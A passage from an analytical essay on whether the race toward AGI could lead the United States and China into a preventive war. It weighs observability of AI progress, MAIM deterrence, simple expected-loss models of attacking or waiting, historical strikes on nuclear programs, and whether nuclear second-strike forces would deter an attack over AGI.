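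On December 2, American security agencies announced that several AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. The agencies said the discoveries were not "an immediate and widespread threat", but the National Security Agency told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the White House repeated the reassurance the next day, after meeting the companies.

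In this case, outsiders could not be sure for two weeks whether an American company could break encryption, which would be a major military advantage. Anthropic had shared its results with the American government, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says no immediate threat uncovered by encryption flaws*, but a foreign government had to rely on rumors and then on assurances from the country it was worried about. The rumors caused no international crisis, but they might have been more dangerous if the United States and China had already been in a confrontation over Taiwan.

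Automated research may be the most important indicator, because it could make a lead last. It is also the hardest to check, because outsiders depend on figures published by laboratories such as Anthropic, and a laboratory that wanted to hide a sudden improvement could stop publishing them. ARC Prize is still exploring how a future benchmark might evaluate recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

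### How much the signs should count

A simple calculation shows how a government could misread these indicators. Suppose, as in the earlier examples, that an attack does as much harm as a 9-point rise in the risk of national ruin. Suppose also that it would lower that risk by 30 points if the rival was close to a decisive lead, and not at all otherwise. The government should then attack only if it puts the chance that the rival is that close above 30% (9 ÷ 30).

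The government starts with a 5% estimate, or odds of 1 to 19, that a rival is close to a decisive lead. Then it sees an enormous new data center. If a rival close to such a lead is twice as likely to build one as a rival that is not, the odds double to 2 to 19, or 9.5%. Large chip orders, a hiring spree and record test scores follow, and the government thinks each is also twice as likely if the rival is close. If it doubles the odds each time, it ends at 16 to 19, or 46%, and an attack seems justified.

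But the four signs are not independent. A company that has just raised a lot of money would build, buy, hire and improve its scores whether or not it was near a decisive lead, so the right answer is probably much closer to 9.5% than to 46%. Nuclear tests avoid this problem because a confirmed test is almost conclusive by itself. Without a conclusive sign, a frightened government may add up weak ones as if they were independent.

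### The observability objection to MAIM

The lack of a clear sign is a particular problem for MAIM, the proposal to deter bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares MAIM to nuclear deterrence. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) objects that MAIM requires states to observe each other's progress toward superintelligence, which is harder than Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang admit. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, adds that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, since a country knows when it has been attacked with nuclear weapons.

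In a related criticism, RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) warned in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that each side would watch the other's AI development with near-paranoid intensity, and that the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". CNAS's own analysis has the same problem. It divides the race into phases, including one in which a single state is on the cusp of AGI and one in which it alone has AGI. CNAS concedes that the phases might blur together if AGI's arrival turns out to be "neither discrete nor observable". Policymakers might then not know which phase they were in.

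In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of MAIM, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out that intelligence agencies spy on rivals' technology, and prepare ways to disrupt it, even when little is at stake. They also expect Chinese analysts to be as alert to the importance of AI as American ones. This is a convincing argument that governments will look for signs of superintelligence, but a less convincing one that they will recognize them. Still, spies can sometimes do very well. The Soviet Union had several inside the Manhattan Project, and AI companies are probably easier to penetrate than wartime Los Alamos was.

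The objection weakens MAIM as a deterrent more than it weakens the prediction that states will sabotage each other. A government can be deterred only if it knows roughly which actions its rival will punish, but it can commit sabotage on suspicion alone. It loses little by secretly corrupting a training run if the suspicion turns out to be wrong. The lack of a clear trigger may therefore do more to prevent wars than to prevent cyberattacks.

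### Attacking without a trigger

Leaders have used force without waiting for unmistakable proof. Israel and the United States bombed Iran in June 2025 based on estimates, though Iran had never tested a nuclear bomb and American intelligence agencies did not think it had decided to build one. The 2003 invasion of Iraq also rested on estimates.

Leaders can also set their own red lines. In 2012 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, held up a drawing of a bomb at the United Nations and drew a red line across it at the point where Iran would have enough medium-enriched uranium to move quickly to a weapon. Enrichment is gradual, much like progress in AI, but Netanyahu still picked a point. A government could do the same for AGI, for example by declaring that it would not accept a fully automated AI laboratory in a rival country. CNAS recommends that the United States track performance thresholds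 as well as inputs, which would give it the information to set such a line.

But leaders can ignore their own red lines, even though drawing one gives them a reason to act. Iran began enriching uranium to 60% in 2021, far beyond the medium level that Netanyahu had warned about, and Israel did not bomb Iran's enrichment plants until four years later. A line for AGI would be easier to move than Netanyahu's, because inspectors can measure uranium enrichment but there is no agreed way to measure a laboratory's autonomy.

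The best reply to the sceptics is that a hidden arrival might lead a government to act earlier. Suppose it thinks a rival could turn AGI into a decisive advantage within three months, but its own spies would take six months to find out that the rival had AGI. Proof would come too late, so the government would have to act on weaker signs or accept the risk. This argument depends on AGI giving a decisive advantage that quickly. If armies and economies take years to make use of AGI, a government that notices six months late has lost very little.

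### Deliberate attack and miscalculation

There could be no visible trigger for war, either because progress is gradual or because a breakthrough is secret. Gradual progress makes a deliberate attack less likely, since waiting a little longer never looks obviously fatal. A leader who wanted war would also have trouble persuading generals, legislators and allies without a dramatic event. Mazarr thinks gradual progress is more likely than a secret breakthrough, and reports that neither Washington nor Beijing seems to expect a sudden strategic defeat. He accepts that this could change if a single profound threshold appeared.

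A secret breakthrough is more dangerous. The rival would have no clear reason to attack when the breakthrough happened, but it might attack because it suspected one that had not happened. The KGB's operation RYaN shows how such suspicion can reinforce itself. Moscow told its officers in London to report things like how many lights were on in the Ministry of Defence at night. Some officers thought this was absurd but sent in reports anyway, and the reports strengthened Moscow's fears of a nuclear attack. An intelligence service ordered to look for signs of AGI would likewise keep finding things to report.

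Even so, the Soviet Union did not attack. An intelligence service can report alarming signs for years before leaders believe them strongly enough to start a war, particularly against a nuclear power. The lack of a clear trigger therefore probably lowers the risk of deliberate attack slightly more than it raises the risk of miscalculation. Other considerations, such as fear of retaliation, seem to matter more, since Johnson had a clear trigger in 1964 and did not attack, while Israel and the United States attacked Iran in 2025 without one.

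An event other than the arrival of AGI could also trigger a preventive war. Mazarr expects a series of alarming incidents in which people misuse AI or lose control of it, such as an attack on critical infrastructure. He does not think any of them would give one country a decisive advantage, and he expects few of the deliberate ones to come from great powers. But a government that had spent years looking for signs of AGI might suspect a rival of such an attack, and it would have to decide within days whether it was right.

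## How leaders act when they are unsure what AGI is worth

To apply the inequality, leaders have to guess how much power AGI would give a rival, how long the rival would keep its lead, and how much an attack would achieve. Doubt about these things can make them more or less likely to attack. War is sure to bring losses now, while the danger it is meant to prevent may not exist, which is a reason to hold off. But leaders may also fear losing their country if they hold off and the danger is real.

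### Perception and reality

In their edited collection, Kreps and colleagues credit Mueller with distinguishing strategic reality, which is what AGI can do, from strategic perception, which is what leaders think it can do or soon will. Mueller argues that the speed of progress toward AGI and the consequences of reaching it matter less for stability than what leaders believe about them.

In his account, the AI race leads to war only if AI gives leaders a motive for using force, such as insecurity or overconfidence, and deterrence then fails. Deterrence fails when leaders decide that force is a good idea given the consequences they expect. A false belief can cause either step. For example, leaders might wrongly fear a disarming strike, or wrongly hope that nobody would trace a cyberattack on a rival's laboratories.

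According to Mueller, enthusiasts expect AGI to provide offensive military and cyber power that nobody can defend against, defences that would stop even a large nuclear strike, explosive economic growth, and tools for manipulating rival political systems. Nobody has yet seen AI provide any of them, so a leader who fears them is relying on forecasts.

Burdette and Demelash find four beliefs about AGI most dangerous: that it will bring explosive growth, decisive military advantages, rapid change and a lasting lead. A leader who doubts any of them has a reason to wait. But these beliefs tend to occur together, because someone who thinks AI will soon do its own research is likely to hold all four.

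*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a RAND exercise in which participants advised the American president. In the scenario, China first decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company asked for government support, saying it had crossed a threshold that amounted to AGI. Participants who thought AGI would give an advantage to the first country to reach it recommended more aggressive responses, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. Those who worried more about AI's dangers to humanity were more willing to give up some advantage to reach an understanding with China.

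The exercise does not prove that the belief caused the aggressiveness. Nobody assigned participants their beliefs, and people already hostile to China may have been more likely to believe in a first-mover advantage. Many of the recommendations were also far short of war, such as investing more in AI and relaxing energy regulations. Participants also wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether a lead in AGI would last, which is what a cautious government would wait to learn.

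Clark warns that by telling leaders how powerful AI may become, advisers help them prepare but also give them the belief that makes an attack more likely. Mueller advises a country in the lead not to oversell AGI when its rival feels insecure. He concedes that the American government has little influence over how AGI is described compared with AI companies, which need to attract investors.

### The case for waiting

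The argument for restraint is that leaders can often learn more before they decide. Suppose attacking now would remove the threat completely, at a loss of 10 units. There is a 10% chance that the threat is real, in which case it would cause a loss of 50. Waiting a year would reveal whether the threat is real, and the government could still attack then, at a loss of 15.

If the government attacks now, it loses 10 whether or not the threat is real. If it waits, it has a 90% chance of losing nothing and a 10% chance of losing 15, so its expected loss is 1.5. If it decides never to attack, its expected loss is 5 (10% of 50), so waiting is the best of the three options. The table shows how the comparison changes if the threat is more likely to be real.

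| Chance that the threat is real | Attack now | Wait, then attack only if it is real | Never attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 1.5 | 5 |
| 30% | 10 | 4.5 | 15 |
| 70% | 10 | 10.5 | 35 |

Attacking now is the best choice only if the chance is above 67% (10 ÷ 15). If a government had to choose between attacking now and never attacking, the threshold would be only 20% (10 ÷ 50). Leaders who can wait therefore need to be much surer before they attack.

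The example probably makes attacking look better than it would be. Even if the threat were certain, an attack that removed only a fifth of the danger would prevent 10 units of loss and cause 10, so it would never be worth doing. A war between nuclear powers could also do as much harm as the threat itself. Mueller expects AI to make events less predictable, but says leaders tend to avoid wars when they know the risks are large.

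A government can also make waiting safer. Frelinger and Mueller urge the United States to prioritize avoiding disaster whatever course AGI takes, and to keep as many long-term options open as possible. They recommend making the AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons. In the example, these steps would reduce the 50 units lost if the threat is real.

The case for waiting is much weaker when a government can attack secretly with little loss to itself. Suppose that sabotage today would mean a loss of only 1 unit, but that the rival will fix the weakness within a year, leaving only the open attack, with its loss of 15. If sabotage always worked, the loss would be 1, compared with 1.5 from waiting, so even a cautious government should go ahead. If a failed attempt left the government free to wait as before, sabotage would be worth trying as long as it worked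 more than two times in three. Mueller notes that attacks small enough to hide may have more limited effects, so sabotage might not work that often.

### The case for assuming the worst

In the example, the severity of the threat is not enough to justify an attack, though people who want to act early usually stress it. If the threat would cause a loss of 1,000 instead of 50, the expected loss from waiting would still be only 1.5, because the government would learn the truth in time to act. But if waiting might be too late, a 10% chance of a loss of 1,000 makes attacking now the better choice when there is more than about a 9% chance that the rival would win during the year.

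Waiting is also less useful if the government learns nothing from it. Suppose the loss from the threat is again 50, and there is a 30% chance that the threat is real. If the government knows no more after a year, the odds are the same but an attack would bring greater losses. Waiting is then worthwhile only if there is at least about an even chance that the government will learn within the year whether the threat is real.

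The political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks the question could stay unsettled for a long time. In her chapter of the collection, she argues that the greatest danger is the ambiguous period before AGI arrives. She builds on the political scientist Robert Jervis's idea of the security dilemma, in which a state that arms to protect itself makes others feel less safe. If they can't tell whether its new weapons are defensive, they assume the worst and may strike early instead of facing a stronger enemy later. She points to the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other. She thinks rivals will find AI even harder to judge.

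Kreps therefore thinks a faster, more open race might be safer. It would shorten the ambiguous period, and AGI could help rivals forecast how a crisis might escalate and so misread each other less. She assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away and that governments can track each other's progress through published tests and computing use.

Kreps's argument about ambiguity is more convincing than her argument for speed. A faster race would worsen the corner-cutting that Brundage warns about. It might not be more open either, since Kreps admits that a state that reveals its progress may lose out to one that hides it. In a fast but secret race, leaders would face a larger shift in power with the same doubts and less time to resolve them. Ambiguity gives leaders more chances to make a mistake, but also a reason not to trust any single warning, and the crises she cites did not lead to a war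 between the two superpowers.

### How doubt can cause a war

Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, political scientists at Yale, showed in "Known Unknowns" (2014) how doubt about a rival's weapons program can lead rational governments to war. In their model, one state decides whether to invest in a program that would make it much stronger, and another decides whether to attack before the program is finished.

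If the second state can see everything, there is no war. Either the program is not worth fighting over, and the first state completes it in peace, or it is worth fighting over, and the threat of attack deters the first state from starting.

Suppose one state could build a weapon in secret and its rival has only unreliable intelligence. Neither can follow a fixed policy. If the first state knew it would not be attacked, it would be tempted to build in secret and reveal the weapon only once it was finished. But if it always built, its rival would always attack. So the first state sometimes builds, and its rival sometimes attacks without proof. Some of these attacks hit states that have no program.

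Such mistakes could be common. In the earlier example, a government would lose 10 by attacking and 50 from the threat. If waiting would reveal nothing, it has equal reason to attack or hold back when it puts the chance of a secret program at 20%. If it sometimes attacks at that level of suspicion, four out of five of those attacks will hit a country with no program. The policy can still be rational, because the risk of an attack discourages other countries from building in secret.

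The model fits AGI only partly. The United States and China both invest in AI openly, and neither has deterred the other from doing so. In the model, that happens when preventing the power shift is not worth a war. But private companies make most of the American investments, and they may not think much about the risk of a foreign attack. The model applies better to each country's progress in AI, which the country can hide.

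### Iraq in 2003

Debs and Monteiro use their model to explain the American invasion of Iraq. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had restarted its nuclear program and would probably have a bomb within the decade if nobody stopped it. The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed. That month President Bush said in Cincinnati that the United States could not wait for "the final proof", which might come as a mushroom cloud.

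Waiting was already producing information. United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, and on March 7, 2003, the head of the IAEA, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear program. Hans Blix, who led the inspections for chemical and biological weapons, said the remaining work would take months. The invasion began less than two weeks later. American inspectors eventually concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991.

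The Bush administration had several reasons not to wait. Iraq had hidden much of its earlier weapons program from inspectors, so officials took a lack of evidence as a sign of concealment. They also expected Iraq to be far harder to attack once it had a nuclear bomb. They thought a war in 2003 would be cheap. The White House budget director suggested it would cost $50 billion to $60 billion, but direct spending alone came to more than $800 billion, and about 4,500 American troops died.

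The attacks of September 11, 2001, also changed how American leaders thought about unlikely disasters. According to the journalist Ron Suskind, Vice President Dick Cheney said that if there was a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, the government had to respond as if it were certain. In the example, a 1% chance of losing 1,000 justifies attacking now only if waiting is sure to fail. Historians still dispute how much the fear of weapons mattered in the decision to invade Iraq, since many in the administration already wanted to remove Saddam Hussein.

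Saddam contributed to the mistake by leaving some doubt about his weapons, because he did not want Iran to know how weak he was. An AI company that exaggerates its progress to attract investors could create similar doubt among its government's rivals.

### What Washington appears to believe

Many people in Washington take the idea of a decisive lead in AI seriously. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that senior Biden officials grew more concerned about AGI after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. In March 2025, RAND's Jim Mitre told a Senate committee that AGI might suddenly produce a "decisive wonder weapon" (The Washington Times, 2025). He evidently considered such a weapon worth preparing for, even though four months later he co-wrote the *Bulletin* article arguing that AI probably won't cause a major war.

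Senator Richard Blumenthal told a hearing in 2024 that the latest predictions put AGI one to three years away, according to an essay on Eric Vandenbroeck's website. The same year, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for an AGI effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Alvin Graylin writes that Washington's strategy rests on the belief that whoever wins the race for AGI will gain a permanent advantage. He thinks this view is incomplete and could lead to worse outcomes than the threat itself.

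This is good evidence that the belief is common among officials, legislators and their advisers, but weaker evidence that the president shares it. Trump's order renaming artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence" shows enthusiasm but does not commit him to any view about what a rival could do with the technology. In December 2025 he agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, although they were much better than any that China could make in large numbers. A president who expected the first country with AGI to dominate the world would probably not have done that, unless he thought the sales would keep China dependent on American technology.

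Some American analysts do discuss attacking China. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes a CNAS report on AGI led by former White House official Jacob Stokes. The report considers sabotage if China gets ahead, and suggests that a cyberattack might not provoke large-scale retaliation. The headline implies more support for war than the quoted passages do, since Stokes calls bombing the final and most dangerous option.

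### What Beijing appears to believe

Chinese leaders talk more about using AI than about reaching AGI first. In April 2025 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, held a study session on AI and called for an "application-oriented" approach. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, reads this as a sign that China cares more about adoption than about breakthroughs. Early in 2026, according to TechRadar's *Xi Jinping pushes China's AI ambition but warns against idle capacity*, Xi called AI an epoch-making transformation but warned provincial governments against reckless spending on it. A leader who thought the country's survival depended on winning the race would probably worry less about waste.

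At a conference in Shanghai in July, Xi (2026), in *Full text*, compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. He also asked how people should "get along with thinking machines", which suggests that he expects AI to do more than improve manufacturing. ECNS's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026) reports that he wanted AI to stay under human control and that he urged countries not to overstretch the concept of national security. The last point suits a country facing American export controls, so it is weak evidence of how powerful he thinks AI will become.

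The comparison with steam and electricity fits the view that power comes from spreading a technology through the economy. Leaders could also take it as a warning about falling behind, because Britain's early lead in steam power helped it defeat China in the First Opium War. Chinese leaders often blame their country's later humiliations on having missed the industrial revolution.

Chinese experts also disagree about AGI. According to American Affairs, perhaps the most influential view in China is that AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity. Others expect AGI to come from robots and self-driving cars that learn from the physical world, not from ever larger language models. IAPS finds that influential people in China are more likely than those in the United States to doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence. CNAS considers four interpretations of China's approach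 to AGI and concludes that the truth may be a messy, still-developing mix of all four.

The two governments use different names for their new talks. Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports the American name, while The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026) reports that the Chinese statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Reuters reported that Beijing said it valued Washington's use of the term "super intelligence". China's choice of name may mean that it doubts superintelligence is near, or only that it prefers its own wording.

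Chinese state media have noticed American talk of using force. The Global Times editorial *Military strikes on China’s data centers?* called the options in the CNAS report indistinguishable from terrorism and warned that such ideas might one day become American policy. The editorial shows that Chinese readers are learning about American plans that no government has adopted, but it can't show what Xi believes.

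This evidence suggests that the belief most likely to lead to a preventive attack is stronger in Washington, while China is behind. That lowers the present risk, because a state needs both that belief and a fear of losing to attack. The risk would rise if China took the lead, or if Chinese leaders concluded that the Americans had been right about AGI. IAPS warns that if language models do lead to superintelligence, China's doubters may have left it working on other designs. Beijing could then become alarmed suddenly and late.

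### When doubt has restrained leaders

Israel and the United States had much the same evidence about Syria's reactor in 2007. Bush recalls in his memoir that American intelligence agencies had high confidence that it was a nuclear reactor, but low confidence that Syria had a weapons program. Bush told Olmert that he could not justify an attack without a firmer finding, but Israel attacked without one.

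The table compares that case with others in which leaders were unsure. The entries are judgments about what leaders thought at the time.

| Decision | Main doubt | Expected cost of attacking | Attacking later | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US on China, 1964 | How much a bomb would matter | High | Possible if war broke out anyway | Held back |
| US on Iraq, 2003 | Whether there was a nuclear program | Low | Much harder if Iraq got a bomb | Attacked |
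| US on Syria, 2007 | Whether the reactor was for weapons | High political cost after Iraq | Still possible | Held back |
| Israel on Syria, 2007 | Whether the reactor was for weapons | Bearable | Dangerous once the reactor was running | Attacked |
| Israel on Iran, 2025 | Whether Iran had decided to build a bomb | Lower than in earlier years | Harder as Iran dug in | Attacked |

Leaders had serious doubts in all five cases, so the amount of doubt does not explain who attacked. The attackers thought they could bear the losses and expected an attack to be harder later. Five cases are too few to prove a rule, and leaders who already want a war may persuade themselves that it is urgent and that their losses will be small.

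On this evidence, American and Chinese leaders who were unsure what AGI is worth would probably avoid open war over it, because neither side could expect its losses to be small. Waiting would also be less dangerous for them than it seemed to Bush in 2003. He feared that Iraq would soon have nuclear weapons, but China and the United States already have them. Leaders who find the status quo unbearable may still gamble on war, as Japan's did in 1941.

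A shock could also change what leaders are willing to risk. Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, recall that the Bush administration planned to reduce America's commitments abroad until the September 11 attacks. A catastrophe involving AI could similarly change the mind of a government that had long doubted AGI was worth a war.

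## Whether nuclear weapons would deter an attack over AGI

A government that felt sure AGI was worth a war would still have to consider its rival's nuclear weapons. The United States, Russia and China can each destroy the others' largest cities. No country that suffered strikes on its nuclear program could do that to its attacker. Sceptics conclude that attacking a nuclear power could start a nuclear war, so q is high. They also conclude that a country with its own nuclear weapons has little reason to fear conquest by a rival with AGI, so w0 is low. One can accept either conclusion and reject the other, because q depends on the rival's weapons and w0 on the country's own.

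### What nuclear weapons changed

Fearon defends both conclusions in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues. He uses "AGI" for everything from today's models to superintelligence, so his argument covers the more extreme forecasts too. He starts from a point the strategist Thomas Schelling made in the 1960s. An army once had to defeat the enemy's forces before it could do the most damage to the enemy's cities, but a nuclear missile can destroy a city while the army defending it is undefeated. A country certain to lose a war can therefore still inflict a catastrophe on the winner.

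Fearon's example is North Korea. It has less than half of South Korea's population and 7% of America's, and its economy is tiny. Before nuclear weapons, a country like that would have been helpless against a determined great power unless another great power defended it. Fearon thinks North Korea can now deter an invasion on its own. The United States has thousands more warheads but has not been able to make the Kim family stop building theirs.

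North Korea is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because fear for Seoul had already helped to deter an American attack in 1994, long before the North tested a bomb. India and Pakistan offer a clearer comparison. In 1971, when neither had nuclear weapons, India invaded East Pakistan, which became Bangladesh. In December 2001, when both had them, gunmen attacked India's parliament, and India blamed groups based in Pakistan. It kept several hundred thousand troops on the border for about ten months but did not cross it. An invasion would have risked a nuclear strike on Delhi, though American pressure also held India back.

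Fearon expects that a country with AGI, even if its economy grew enormously and its drones won every battle, still could not safely invade a country able to destroy some of its cities.

He compares war between great powers before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the bigger and more skillful side usually wins. An intense crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which the two sides bid by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war or even by using a few nuclear weapons. A country that has lost every conventional battle can still bid, so the outcome depends at least as much on which side cares more as on which is stronger. Kim Jong Un would probably risk more to stay in power than any foreign government would risk to remove him.

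If a country with AGI tried to conquer a nuclear rival, the rival would be in Kim's position. It would be fighting for survival and the attacker only for gain, so the attacker should expect to back down first as the risk of nuclear war rose.

Nuclear weapons might not deter a preventive attack over AGI. Chinese leaders who thought American AGI threatened their survival might also think that stopping it mattered more to them than some data centers in Virginia mattered to Washington, and so expect Washington to back down after a strike. But Washington would probably see missiles landing in Virginia as a vital matter too. If each side expected the other to back down, both might keep raising the risk of nuclear war. Fearon accepts that this risk never disappears and that it grows with how much the two states care about the dispute, and he mentions Berlin, Cuba, Kashmir and Taiwan. Leaders who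 believed the boldest forecasts about AGI would care at least as much about it.

### The forces that would have to fail

The figures below are estimates for 2026. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), is the source for the Chinese figures and the size of the Russian stockpile. The American figures come from the Federation of American Scientists' *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (2026), and the number of deployed Russian warheads from ExchangeMonitor's *Russia maintains largest nuclear weapons stockpile, report says* (2026). New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. The two governments exchanged official data under it until Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

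| Country | Usable warheads | Deployed with missiles or bombers | Hardest to destroy |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3,700 | 1,770 | About 970 warheads on submarine missiles |
| Russia | 4,400 | About 1,770 | Submarines and truck-mounted missiles |
| China | 620 | 34 at most | Truck-mounted missiles and six submarines |

An attacker that destroyed every American missile silo and bomber base would still face hundreds of warheads on submarines at sea. Any Chinese or Russian government considering bombing American data centers would have to plan for that.

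China's forces are more vulnerable. It normally stores the vast majority of its warheads apart from their missiles, so a surprise attack on the storage sites might destroy much of the arsenal. China has also promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, and an American planner might infer that conventional bombing would not lead to nuclear retaliation. For both reasons, q is probably lower for an American attack on China than for a Chinese attack on the United States.

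The risk that China would respond with nuclear weapons is still not low. An attack over AGI would probably come after months of hostility, in which China could put warheads on its missiles. Many American experts also doubt that China would keep its promise not to use nuclear weapons first if it were losing a major war. China is also expanding its arsenal. The US Defense Department thinks it has loaded more than 100 missiles into three new silo fields, and Kristensen and Korda expect the arsenal to keep growing for the next decade.

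A much weaker arsenal deterred the United States in 1961. The Soviet Union then had only a handful of missiles that could reach American cities. During that year's crisis over Berlin, White House aides studied a surprise attack on the Soviet nuclear forces and thought it had a good chance of working. President Kennedy never ordered one. His aides could not guarantee that no Soviet bomb would get through.

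### Why a disarming strike is hard even for AGI

The sceptical case depends on second-strike capability, the ability of a country's nuclear forces to survive an attack and retaliate. If AGI let one country destroy all of another's nuclear weapons at once, or shoot down every missile it launched, the second country could not retaliate. Fearon thinks neither is likely.

To disarm Russia or China, an attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, truck-mounted missiles, bombers and hidden stores of warheads at almost the same moment. Suppose the target has 100 launchers and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each. If the outcomes are independent, the attacker has only a 37% chance of destroying all 100 (0.99^100). To raise that to 90%, it would need a 99.9% chance against each launcher.

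Real failures would not be independent. If one AI system tracked every launcher, it might get all of them right or make the same mistake about many. That could make a perfect strike more likely than 37%, but the attacker would have no way to find out, because it can test a missile but can't rehearse destroying another country's arsenal. Fearon doubts that even AGI could reliably estimate the odds for thousands of uncertain steps that nobody has ever tried together.

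He also relies on Edward Geist, whose book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) examines whether AI could make such a strike possible. As Fearon reports it, Geist argues that sensor fusion, the combining of data from many sensors into one picture of where everything is, may be too complex a problem for any computer to solve, even a quantum computer.

If satellites photograph 20 identical missile trucks on three occasions, a computer trying to work out which pictures show the same truck faces about 6 × 10^36 possible ways to match them. If the defender adds 20 decoys, the number rises to about 7 × 10^95. No known method always finds the best match quickly when there are three or more sets of pictures.

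An attacker might still be able to track China's launchers. Computers often find good answers to problems of this kind without finding the best one, and a satellite that watched a launcher continuously would not have to match pictures. But an attacker needs a nearly perfect answer, and the defender can keep making the problem harder by building more decoys, which are much cheaper than missiles.

A defender can also make decisions at random. If a general chooses a route by tossing coins in a closed room, no AI can predict the route, because the information does not exist until the coins land. Submarines could also hide where no enemy navy can follow. Fearon relays a suggestion that the United States, Russia and China could put theirs in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai.

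An attacker might try a cyberattack on the systems that control nuclear weapons because that seems easier than finding the weapons. Fearon argues that damage to communications would be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. Countries can also disconnect these systems from outside networks more thoroughly than they do now, though this would not protect them completely. The Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010, reached machines that had no internet connection. For radio messages, Fearon suggests adding paper tables of random codes, which, if used properly, would withstand even the kind of code-breaking people feared during the encryption scare of November 2026.

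Fearon thinks a perfect missile defense is even less likely. Some newer missiles change course in flight, and attackers can add decoys here too. Countries can also bypass the defenses. Russia developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean, partly because it worried about American missile defense. In November 2025 it launched a submarine to carry the torpedo. A month earlier it tested a nuclear-powered cruise missile, Burevestnik, and claimed that it flew 14,000 km in about 15 hours. Kristensen and Korda think Burevestnik is probably still several years from deployment. A desperate government could even smuggle small nuclear bombs into its enemy's cities in advance, much as drug traffickers move drugs.

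Fearon allows one exception. If AGI could control the minds of particular people, such as an enemy's generals, he does not know what a country could do about it. He considers such powers fanciful and objects that if people may imagine AGI doing anything the laws of physics permit, no policy can protect against it. His objection is a reasonable way to set priorities, but it doesn't show that AGI will be unable to find a weakness nobody has thought of.

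His claim also assumes that countries maintain their forces. He grants that AGI could make a first strike more likely to succeed against an arsenal that stayed as it is today. A defender would then have to respond, and might do so late.

### How fear changes the calculation

The inequality shows how much protection a given nuclear risk provides. If nuclear war were the only drawback of attacking, any nuclear risk above 2% should deter leaders who think an attack would cut their chance of ruin from 5%, if they wait, to 3%. Leaders who think an attack would cut that chance from 40% to 20% would accept a nuclear risk of up to 20%.

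| Chance of ruin if they wait | Chance of ruin after an attack | Highest nuclear risk worth accepting | The same, with other costs of 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3% | 2% | None |
| 20% | 10% | 10% | 6% |
| 40% | 20% | 20% | 16% |

The exact limit for the most frightened government is 25%, because nuclear war adds nothing to its losses in the 20% of cases where it would be ruined anyway.

Suppose an attack on a rival's data centers has a 50% chance of leading to open war, and one such war in ten goes nuclear. Then q is 5%, which is enough to stop the calm government but not the frightened one. Nuclear deterrence therefore works best on governments that have little reason to attack. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) likewise argues that governments could consider the risk of nuclear war "a price worth paying" if they see an AI-armed America as a threat to their existence.

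But a nuclear power can arrive at a w0 of 40% only if it decides that its own weapons will not protect it. OscarD puts the chance that the only country with superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage above 50%, partly because it might undermine its rivals' second strike. A reader who had looked into the question replied that the chance was below 10%, mainly because second-strike forces are so hard to defeat. If a country with such an advantage had an 80% chance of ruining its rival, w0 would be at least 40% on OscarD's estimate and at most 8% on the reader's. If an attack would halve the danger, the highest acceptable nuclear risk would be at least 20% on OscarD's estimate and at most 4% on the reader's. Most of the disagreement about deterrence is over whether AI can defeat nuclear forces.

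Patell and Guest think the demanding assumptions probably won't hold in full. A rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get one, or that it would use one to destroy other countries. If it gives each of these three even odds, its w0 is only 12.5%.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a formal model that appears to contradict Fearon. In the model, a first strike in a nuclear standoff is worthwhile only if the prize is larger than (I + (1 − π)D)/π, where π is the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal, D is the damage from retaliation and I is the cost of launching the strike. Second-strike forces deter an attack by lowering π. If D is 100 and I is 1, the prize must be worth more than about 12 when the strike is 90% likely to succeed, and more than 910 when it is 10% likely to succeed.

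In the model, no such restraint exists in the race to AGI, because the winner is assumed to dominate the loser so completely that the loser can't retaliate. Fearon denies this assumption, since a country that lost the race would still have its nuclear weapons. The model also concerns a different kind of preemption, which a Lowy Institute commentary with a similar argument explains as launching an unsafe AGI before the rival does, not attacking the rival. Nuclear weapons could therefore prevent a war over AGI even if they failed to slow the race.

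### When leaders think their deterrent is failing

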